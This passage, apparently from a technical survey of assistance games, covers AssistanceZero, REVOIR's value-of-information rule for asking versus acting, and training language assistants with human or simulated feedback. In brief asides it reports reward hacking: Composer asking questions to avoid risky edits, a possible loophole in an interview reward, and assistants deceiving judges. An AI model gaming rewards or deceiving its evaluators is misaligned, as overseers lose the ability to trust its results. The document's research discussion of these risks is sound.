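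This shortcut works because the reward adds up block by block. Suppose a house is equally likely to be all stone or all brick. The goal head can give each wall block a 50% chance of being stone, but it can't represent the fact that all the blocks will match. The assistant needs only the 50% to score the next block, and once the person places a stone, the network can revise its predictions for the whole house. Many goals don't divide up like this. For example, the value of a hotel booking in Lisbon depends on the flight dates, and separate probabilities for each booking would leave out that connection.

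AssistanceZero only partly answers Shah's main objection. The assistant worked with real people it had never trained with and built houses it had never seen, and in simulation it did just as well without the search. Deep learning had therefore found a program that behaves like an assistant without the search. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the task was the same. The simulated human in training was nearly always working towards the planned house, so a program that continued what the person had started would often have behaved like one that inferred what the person wanted. Testing the assistant with people who misread their plan or change their mind would help distinguish the two programs.

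Other critics have argued that the hardest part of CIRL is the rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and that the theory leaves this rule mostly unspecified. AssistanceZero learns the rule by practising with a simulated human, so it can pick up mistakes from the simulation. In Minecraft, researchers can check the simulation against recordings of people following a known plan, but this would be much harder for tasks in which nobody can write the plan down.

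Shah has used deep learning to solve some assistance games and doesn't consider them irrelevant to it. But Shah thinks they address what an AI system should do, while the more pressing problem is getting a trained system to do it. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend their method to language models, where the same problem would arise with far more varied tasks and people.

More varied training can help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields even when the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they went back to collecting apples. A building assistant could similarly train with simulated people who make many kinds of mistakes, which would probably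 require recordings of more than five people.

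## A language assistant that chooses between asking and acting

The Minecraft assistant placed blocks when it was confident enough, without asking the builder anything, and she broke the ones she didn't want. An assistant that works through conversation can also ask its user what they mean before it starts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for choosing between asking and acting. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game and uses an existing language model without further training.

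In one test question, a user asks "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played the part in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The user knows which film she means, but the assistant doesn't. It can ask her, or it can name one actor and see whether she objects.

### Messages as moves

The players take turns, and the user goes first. She can send a request, an answer, a correction or a message that ends the conversation. The assistant can ask a question or act, which means giving an answer or doing something in the world, such as heating a pan. The state is the conversation so far, plus the state of the world if the assistant can change it. Both players receive a reward for the final result, minus a penalty for the user's time and effort. As in Minecraft, if the model of the user is fixed, the assistant's problem becomes a POMDP.

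Here θ is what the user means, written as a sentence. The Minecraft assistant could hold its belief as 11,000 probabilities because every house used the same grid, but nobody can list everything a person might mean. REVOIR therefore has the language model propose up to five readings of the request and gives each one a probability. In theory, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each message from the user:

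new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(message | θ).

A language model can calculate how probable a message is, but typos and length affect the result too much. REVOIR instead has the model rate, from 0 to 10, how well each reading fits the whole conversation, and divides each rating by the total. If the 1947 film gets 9 and the remake gets 6, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the user then says she means the one from the nineties, the ratings might change to 0 and 10.

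These ratings are only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. The model's instructions define 5 as neutral and 10 as strongly consistent. If an answer strongly supports one of five readings and has no bearing on the other four, the supported reading gets a probability of only 10/30, or one third.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much an agent can expect its result to improve if it learns something before acting. Suppose naming the right actor is worth 1 and naming the wrong one is worth 0. Naming Gwenn without asking then has an expected value of 0.6. If the assistant asks which film she means and she answers clearly, it will name the right actor, which is worth 1. Asking raises the expected value by 0.4, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to her is less than that.

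REVOIR estimates this by simulation. The language model writes five possible questions and, for each, predicts what the user would reply under each of the five readings. For each of these 25 replies, it updates the belief and estimates how good its next answer would be. The assistant asks the best question only if its value, minus the costs, is higher than the value of acting now.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar calculation for conversations that end when the assistant acts. It shows that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when to ask, because the stakes also matter. In the paper's experiments, guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure in both cases, and asking one question would reveal the answer but deduct 0.5 points. For the animal, guessing is worth 0.6 points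 on average and asking is worth 0.5, so the assistant should guess. For the disease, guessing is worth 6 and asking is worth 9.5, so it should ask.

The question removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty in both cases. A method that values questions only by their information gain would value it equally in both, just as Shah's household robot valued a question about dinner as highly as one about aliens. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) nevertheless scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This measure works well when nearly all the uncertainty matters to the task. Dong and colleagues compared their method with others, including ones that ask until the model's confidence passes a threshold. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

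### When the user can correct a mistake

REVOIR also considers what happens if the assistant acts first and the user corrects it. Suppose a question costs 0.1 and a correction costs 0.2, because the user has to read a wrong answer before she writes back. There is a 60% chance that the first answer is right and a 40% chance that she has to correct it, so acting first is worth

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

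Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A correction subtracts twice as much as a question, but she needs to make a correction only 40% of the time.

| What happens after a mistake | Act first | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the action is final | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ask |
| She corrects it at a cost of 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Act |
| She corrects it at a cost of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Ask |

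With these probabilities, acting first is better if the penalty for a correction is less than 0.25. It probably is for the Santa question, but the penalty for cancelling a hotel room may well be higher.

The calculation also assumes that she notices the mistake. If she notices only 80% of the time, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.856, and the assistant should ask. People often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognize a wrong one. A user who meant the 1994 film and sees only the name Edmund Gwenn may not realize that the assistant answered about a different film.

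To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction for every answer at 1 minus the probability of the most likely reading, which is 0.4 here. This can make it overvalue a vague answer. Suppose an answer would be worth 0.6 under either reading and the user would accept it without comment. REVOIR would still add the 0.32 from a possible correction, value the answer at 0.92 instead of 0.6, and decide not to ask.

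### Ambiguous questions about facts

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, simulated the user and was given each question's intended meaning. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The conversation ended with the assistant's first answer in one version of the test, while the other version let the user correct the assistant up to five times.

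A message was penalized only if it exceeded a word limit. Beyond the limit, the penalty rose steadily with length, reaching 1 at twice the limit. Because short questions and corrections were not penalized, asking and acting first would be equally good in the two-film example, and REVOIR acts when there is a tie.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write a thought before each action. The entropy threshold method asks questions until the model's uncertainty is low enough. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that assigns value to reducing uncertainty instead of improving the answer.

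| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, lowest word limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
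| REIGN, highest word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| ReAct, given the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

With this model, REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct is that it needs fewer questions and corrections. At the lowest word limits, it needed roughly half as many to produce answers that scored about the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than ReAct, which asked very little.

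REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, as the theory predicts. At the highest word limits, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85. At the lowest limits, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24 because the corrections outnumbered the questions REVOIR had avoided. The other methods asked more questions in nearly every case, even though ReAct was told it could answer sooner and rely on corrections.

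More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they understood it. Models may still ask more on harder tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

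With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat every method that talked to the user. It did this by covering several interpretations of a question instead of asking which one the user meant or choosing one itself. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The scoring didn't penalise long answers if they stayed on topic and included what the user wanted. Covering every interpretation works well for a question about films, but not for booking a hotel, because the traveller can stay in only one.

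The better decisions also take more computing. At the lowest word limits, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, while ReAct used 2,600. At the highest limits, REVOIR used 21,500. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user's time matters much more than the model's.

A more serious limit is that no real user took part. Nine people read recorded conversations, were shown the intended meaning, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, so the simulation probably produced more corrections than real users would. When people preferred one of two answers, the automatic score matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases, which makes differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table hard to interpret.

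REVOIR was also tested with a simulated user who paid less attention than it assumes. This user dismissed 20% of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models when the first answer was final.

### Breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text-based simulation in which a robot makes breakfast for someone whose preferences it doesn't know. She might want non-dairy milk, or want her drink served first. The score is the share of her preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

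REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for people whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, compared with 44.1% for Reflection-DPO, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task. The next table covers people new to both, a fairer test because REVOIR's prompt didn't contain their preferences.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
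| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. The rule for choosing between asking and acting doesn't explain all of this, because good questions also depend on a good list of what the person might want. When REVOIR's belief consisted of six complete profiles and it had no examples, it did no better than ReAct and asked about as many questions. It improved greatly when it kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences, such as butter over oil, and again when it saw examples of other people's profiles.

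As in Minecraft, though, separate probabilities can't show that two preferences tend to go together, such as avoiding milk and avoiding butter.

The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, yet REVOIR stopped after about two. One possible reason is that it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a traveller would like one of four hotels, all equally likely, and the right one is worth 1 and the others 0. A chain hotel is worth 0.6 to any traveller. One question would narrow the four hotels to two, and picking one of those would be worth 0.5 on average, less than the chain hotel. The assistant therefore sees no benefit in asking and books the chain hotel. Two questions, with a penalty of 0.1 each, would have found the right hotel, for a total of 0.8.

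The robot also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because REVOIR can't yet plan questions between physical actions. It couldn't start on the toast while waiting for an answer about the eggs, and the person couldn't correct it afterwards. The experiment therefore used the two-phase arrangement that Shah and colleagues criticised, and it couldn't test REVOIR's reasoning about corrections. The other methods in the table could ask questions as they cooked, which put REVOIR at a disadvantage.

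In both experiments, the network's weights stay fixed, as in Minecraft, so what a user explains in one conversation doesn't help in the next. Developers can instead fine-tune a model to ask, as with Reflection-DPO, but then they need training data for the task.

### What the user cannot reach inside a message

REVOIR's user can respond only between messages. This hardly matters if the message is a short answer about a film, but it matters more if a travel assistant takes all ten steps of the Lisbon booking before it writes back. The game's definition also counts actions in the world as moves, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume the user leaves all of them to the assistant. So even if she sees it pick the wrong hotel at step 5, she can't object until after it has paid at step 9. The interaction interval is still one message, but it spans ten steps of the booking, and by the end of it, correcting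 the mistake may take much more time or money than answering a question would have.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a clarification loses value as it is delayed. They removed a detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task. The figures below come from tasks of 6 to 20 actions and show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

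| When the agent got the missing detail | Detail about the goal | Detail about the input data |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In tasks this short, the 10% point comes after the first or second action. By 30%, most of the benefit of knowing the goal was gone. Details about the input, such as which data source to use, kept a little of their value until halfway, but near the end they did more harm than good. Some of these averages come from very few combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

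The agents didn't make up for this by asking early. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### What a shorter step would demand

Developers have started to let users intervene sooner. GPT-5.4 can show a plan at the start so that the user can change its course while it is still working, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes how the GPT-6 models can accept a new instruction while a response is running. The system first finishes its current piece of output and any tool already running on OpenAI's servers, then continues with the new instruction. The step is now closer to a single tool call than to a whole message. But the instruction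 doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel a tool already running, so an objection that arrives during the payment comes too late to stop it.

Steps can be much shorter still. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* describes a model from Thinking Machines Lab that alternates between taking in and producing audio, video and text in 200-millisecond chunks. The user can interrupt the model before it finishes a sentence.

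She can use these chances only if she is paying attention, can follow unfinished work, and can spot a mistake quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, or 225 chunks of 200 milliseconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, or 13,500 chunks. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

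Since the user will do nothing at nearly every step, the assistant has to decide what her silence means. Suppose it is 60% sure of its reading, and assumes that she would object to a wrong one with a probability of 10% at each step. After 20 silent steps, its confidence rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.93.

As with the robot arm's off switch, her silence is evidence only if she was watching. If she wasn't, shorter steps would make the assistant wrongly confident sooner, unless it also assumed she was less likely to object at each step.

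Shorter steps are less demanding when the user does part of the task herself, because her actions show what she wants. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a person can move or speak at every step. In one puzzle, she asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant infers which one she means from where she is heading. Across these puzzles, the assistant gave her true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both her words and her movements, 0.55 with her words alone and 0.31 with her movements alone. It couldn't ask questions, which the researchers left for later work. A traveller who has handed over the whole booking makes no such movements, so an assistant like REVOIR has to infer what she wants from her messages alone.

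## Training language models on feedback given during the task

A traveller who objects to a dawn flight can correct her own booking, but her objection can help the next traveller only if it changes the network's weights. Researchers trained agents on live human feedback long before language models could book flights, and they did it without modelling the problem as a CIRL game.

### Scoring an agent while it acts

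Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches an agent play a computer game and presses one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the person would give to action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Each key press adjusts this function immediately, so the agent's next actions can change. The interaction interval, the label span and the gap between weight updates are all very short.

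An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up future rewards, but a TAMER agent leaves that to its trainer, who can see that a badly placed Tetris piece will cause trouble later and disapprove immediately. This removes most of the credit assignment problem, but people still need time to react. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth until it can climb a hill, each step lasted about 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

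Nine people trained Tetris agents with live feedback, and the agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods had cleared almost none by then, but after thousands of games they reached hundreds of thousands of lines, far above the peak of the agents trained by people. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

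*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep network to apply the method to the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played better than people did. It needed so little feedback because it stored the feedback scores and kept retraining on them. Reusing old scores assumes that a person would score the same action in the same state the same way throughout training.

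In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people can praise a step as an improvement or criticise the same step as a disappointment, depending on how the learner behaved before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group, and in the third it was mediocre for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the third round an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good.

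Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than what the agent usually does. If f is the score and α sets the size of the update, then

change in weights = α f ∇ log π(a | s).

The last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes the action more likely. Praise moves the weights in that direction, and criticism moves them in the opposite one. Once the agent always takes the right action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the agent unlearning it.

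One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the algorithm linked each score to the robot's action six steps earlier. A TAMER agent on the same robot learned the simpler behaviours but tended to forget them. For example, if earlier rewards had been much stronger, one weak reward for staying still could lower the agent's prediction for staying still, and the robot would then drive off. The comparison relies on a single trainer, who knew how COACH worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

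### Four routes for one correction

Suppose a language model picks a 6:10 flight at step 2 of the Lisbon booking. The traveller writes, "Nothing before nine, please," and the model switches to a flight at 10:40. Her message has already improved this trip. A developer who wants it to change the weights as well has at least four options:

| Route | What the developer stores | What training does with it |
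|---|---|---|
| Reward | The choice of the 6:10 flight, with a score of −1 | Makes that choice less likely |
| Imitation | The conversation up to step 2, followed by the 10:40 flight | Makes the corrected choice more likely |
| Preference pair | Both flights, with the 10:40 marked as better | Teaches a reward model to score the 10:40 higher, then trains the assistant on that model |
| User simulator | The conversation and the 6:10 flight, followed by her objection | Teaches a second model to object as she did, then trains the assistant by having it talk to that model |

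To compare the first two routes, suppose there are only two flights and the model picks the 6:10 with a probability of 70%. One COACH-type update with α = 1, applied directly to the scores behind these probabilities, lowers this to 56%. An imitation update with the same α lowers it to 37%. With 30 flights, the difference in information is greater, because a bad score for one flight doesn't show which of the other 29 she would like.

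Imitation and preference pairs share a problem. The model picked the 6:10 flight before it had her objection and the 10:40 flight after reading it. If the developer leaves the objection out of the training example, the model learns to avoid dawn flights for everyone, including people who would happily get up early to save money. If the developer leaves it in, the model learns to obey an objection, which it evidently could do already. Perhaps the best lesson is to ask about departure times before choosing a flight, but neither booking includes that question.

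Developers already use some of these approaches with real people. Cursor turns its users' responses to Composer into rewards, and the crowdworkers who talked to Anthropic's early assistant produced a preference pair at every turn. The methods below mostly use simulated users in training, even when the research is about human feedback.

### Learning to question a non-expert

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses reward-based training. In the paper, a user wants a website but can't write a professional specification or judge a long one written by a model. An interviewing agent splits the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as payment or page layout, and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the agent summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. Another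 model then writes the specification.

The researchers wrote detailed specifications of real websites and used each one as a simulated user's hidden intention. The final score is the share of hidden requirements that the new specification meets. Before any reinforcement learning, interviews led by GPT-5 scored 0.670, while ordinary free-form conversations with the same model scored 0.503.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to conduct the interviews. Its basic reward for a topic was minus the proportion of "don't care" replies, so two such replies to eight questions gave a reward of −0.25. This signal is available during the interview and doesn't require anyone to evaluate the finished specification.

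A second version added an "expert reward", for which a language model checked whether each topic had brought the agent closer to the hidden specification and how well the final document matched it. The next table shows the average percentage of requirements met. Training covered only two of the five parts of a specification. The last two columns are from a test in which GPT-5 updated the tree and wrote the document.

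| Interviewer | Trained parts | Other parts | Trained parts, with GPT-5 | Other parts, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.0 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 60.6 |
| User reward | 60.9 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 61.4 |
| User and expert rewards | 62.0 | 51.8 | 68.7 | 64.0 |

Training with the user reward alone modestly improved results on the parts used for training. On the other parts, results were slightly worse in the training set-up and slightly better with GPT-5, so there is little evidence that the improvement carried over. The combined reward improved all four averages. But the expert reward requires a judge that can see a document describing what the user wants, and such a document usually doesn't exist outside a simulation.

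The user reward also has a loophole. An agent could get the maximum score of zero by asking a single question on which everybody has an opinion, however little it learned. The number of questions fell during training, which the paper describes as greater efficiency. Specifications for the trained parts also improved, so the agent wasn't merely exploiting the loophole, but it might have learned to do so with longer training. Composer exploited a similar one by learning to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

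A fine-tuned model, not a person, played the user during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it against human annotators on 272 unfinished dialogues. The annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and in those cases the model gave the same answer as they did 71% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 had been unsuitable for the role because they didn't say "don't care" or "don't know" as a non-expert would, which is a serious problem when the reward depends on how often the user says "don't care".

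One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases with GPT-5 as the interviewer, and the specifications improved as the interviews went on. This supports the interview format, but it doesn't show that training on real people's replies would work.

Whether the feedback comes during the task again depends on what counts as the task. The user answers during the interview, and her answers can influence later questions, but nobody has started building the website yet. If the task includes the coding, all her feedback comes near the beginning.

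### Judging a message by what follows it

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* compares whole conversations because judging single replies gives little credit to a question that helps later in the conversation. It tests this approach with a simulated teacher and student.

The model in training teaches another language model, whose preferred way of learning it doesn't know at the start. In the main method, a judge compares two complete lessons. Two alternatives compare single turns. In one, the judge guesses how each reply will affect the lesson. The other continues the lesson from both replies and compares the endings. Training on whole lessons worked better than either alternative. With the larger of two teacher models, the judge preferred the best whole-lesson method to standard single-turn RLHF more than nine times in ten.

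The second alternative performed worse even though it takes the future into account. The researchers suggest that this is because its estimates go out of date. The estimates measure how well a reply works if the old teacher continues the lesson, but training changes the teacher. Language models supplied the student's replies and the preferences, so "human feedback" in the title refers to the kind of method, not the source of the data.

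*CollabLLM* (2025) also uses a simulated user, but gives each reply its own reward. It simulates how the collaboration could continue after the reply and estimates the reply's long-term contribution, so a useful question can earn credit at the turn where the model asks it. In a study with 201 real people, this training increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

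The same idea can train the model that gives the feedback. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Caddie to comment on an agent's unfinished work. They stopped the agent at a random step, had the critic write 16 alternative pieces of advice, and let the agent finish the task once with each. Training changed only the critic's weights, making advice that led to success more likely. The reward came from the outcome of the task, without human labels or a simulated user.

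On questions that required evidence from several passages, a small agent's success rate rose from 22% to 47% when it could consult the critic. The critic also helped larger models not used in its training, though in one web research test it lowered a model's success rate from 49% to 45%. This kind of training needs tasks that can restart from the same point 16 times and whose results a program can check. It could teach a critic to notice that an agent is searching in the wrong place, but not to know a particular user's preferences, such as a traveller's dislike of early mornings.

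*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant called Empower, which learns from programs that people have already written, without asking for feedback. It is meant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, a language model estimates the probability of the code that comes next, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.

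Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of about 68%, but adding the fourth reduces it to about 21%. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. They could accept or reject each suggestion while they worked, but these decisions didn't train the assistant. The result suggests that a model can learn when to return control to a person without any record of people taking control back. But programmers don't always want predictable code, and the method can learn about a programmer's unusual preference only from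 what she has already typed.

### Why a correction is hard to reuse

Developers can store a comparison of two finished itineraries and reuse it after the model changes, because the itineraries stay the same. Even when developers need new comparisons, annotators can work from recordings.

A correction during a run is a response to something the assistant has just done. Suppose the updated assistant asks about departure times before it picks a flight. The old log contains her objection to the 6:10, but not her answer to this question or anything that would have followed it. Even small changes to the model soon lead away from the recorded conversations. If the new model makes the same choice as the old one at each step with 90% probability, it has a 35% chance of staying on the recorded path for ten steps and about a 1 in 38,000 chance for 100 steps.

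To continue a task after feedback, training needs either a live person or a model of one, called a user simulator. A user simulator has to do more than an RLHF reward model, which predicts a person's judgement of a finished answer. It has to predict what the person will do next, including in situations that no one has been in before.

The recorded scores can go out of date even if the new model reaches the same state. The people who trained the virtual dog changed their standards according to how it had behaved before. The advantage of an action also changes when the policy does. For example, stopping to ask a question helps an assistant that usually guesses wrong but wastes time if the assistant already knows the answer. Stored feedback can still be useful, as Deep TAMER's success at Bowling shows. Deep TAMER needed only a few thousand steps of play, so the trainer's standards and the agent's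 situation had limited time to change.

Using live people for every update would take a lot of their time. Suppose training takes 60 updates, each using eight website projects with four attempts per project. That makes 1,920 interviews, or 320 hours at ten minutes each, and the developer would have to repeat them for a different reward or a new base model. Training methods that compare several attempts at one task also need a user who starts each attempt afresh, which only a simulated user can do.

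If an agent takes a step every five seconds and the traveller needs 15 seconds to read and reply, the agent will be three steps further on when her message arrives. Unlike a key press, a message can identify the step she disliked, as "not that hotel" does, but the training system still has to connect the message to the right action. TAMER made no update when the trainer pressed nothing, because she might have stopped paying attention, and that rule is also useful here.

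### An assistance game in place of RLHF

At the end of *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could use an assistance game to train language models, with the human as a participant in the task:

- The human and the assistant take turns sending messages, until the human ends the conversation.
- The reward parameters θ are a written description of a task, which only the human can see. Developers would collect a large set of these descriptions.
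- A language model plays the human. Developers could prompt it with the task and might also fine-tune it on real conversations.
- Another language model reads the description and decides at the end whether the assistant has completed the task.

For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the simulated human can't see some of the tests, the assistant still has a reason to fix bugs that she wouldn't notice.

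The assistant has a reason to ask questions when a task is too complicated to explain in one or two messages, because it starts without the description and the reward covers the whole conversation. The outline is also meant to reduce deception. Fooling the simulated traveller wouldn't raise the score if the judge, who reads her real requirements, noticed that a connection was too short.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this outline. Each simulated user has a hidden intention and sends up to five messages. The assistant, a three-billion-parameter model, receives only the conversation. Two language models that also receive the intention then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant on the average of their scores. The experiment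 includes the outline's main parts, but the judges rate the quality of the responses instead of only deciding whether the task is complete.

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user. One version was an ordinary language model with instructions to act like a person. The other had the same starting weights, but the researchers fine-tuned it on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. This is the fourth route in the table of corrections, with real people's replies as the data. They then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants:

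| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the original | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the one trained with the role-player | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's reward in simulation but made no detectable difference to real people. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and write unusually clear messages, so an assistant trained with them rarely encounters confusing or impatient users. Giving the role-player real opening messages and a range of personalities helped on an automatic benchmark, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model helped with the fine-tuned simulator but not with the role-player.

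The gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends on what a particular user wants. In mathematics and programming, the two simulators made no significant difference. This fits the logic of assistance games, because the assistant's uncertainty about the goal matters less when a problem has one correct answer.

The study shows that the outline can work for a small model and short conversations, but it leaves some of the proposal's main claims open. It measured which assistant people preferred and how many checklist items the assistant's answers satisfied, and neither measures deception directly. An assistant can also learn to exploit the biases of the judges that train it, which is why Suh and colleagues used different judges for the benchmark. The assistant may therefore still gain by deceiving the judge, even if it gains nothing by deceiving the human.

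Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations doesn't solve the problem of reuse either. The people in the training data were responding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. A newer assistant makes different mistakes, and people may expect more of it, so the developer will eventually need new conversations.

The hidden intentions can omit preferences that users never mentioned, because a language model wrote them by summarising what users were trying to achieve in recorded conversations. If a traveller accepted a dawn flight without mentioning that she hated it, the summary would probably include only her wish to visit Lisbon. The simulated user would then have no basis for objecting to the flight, nor would the judge have any for marking it down.
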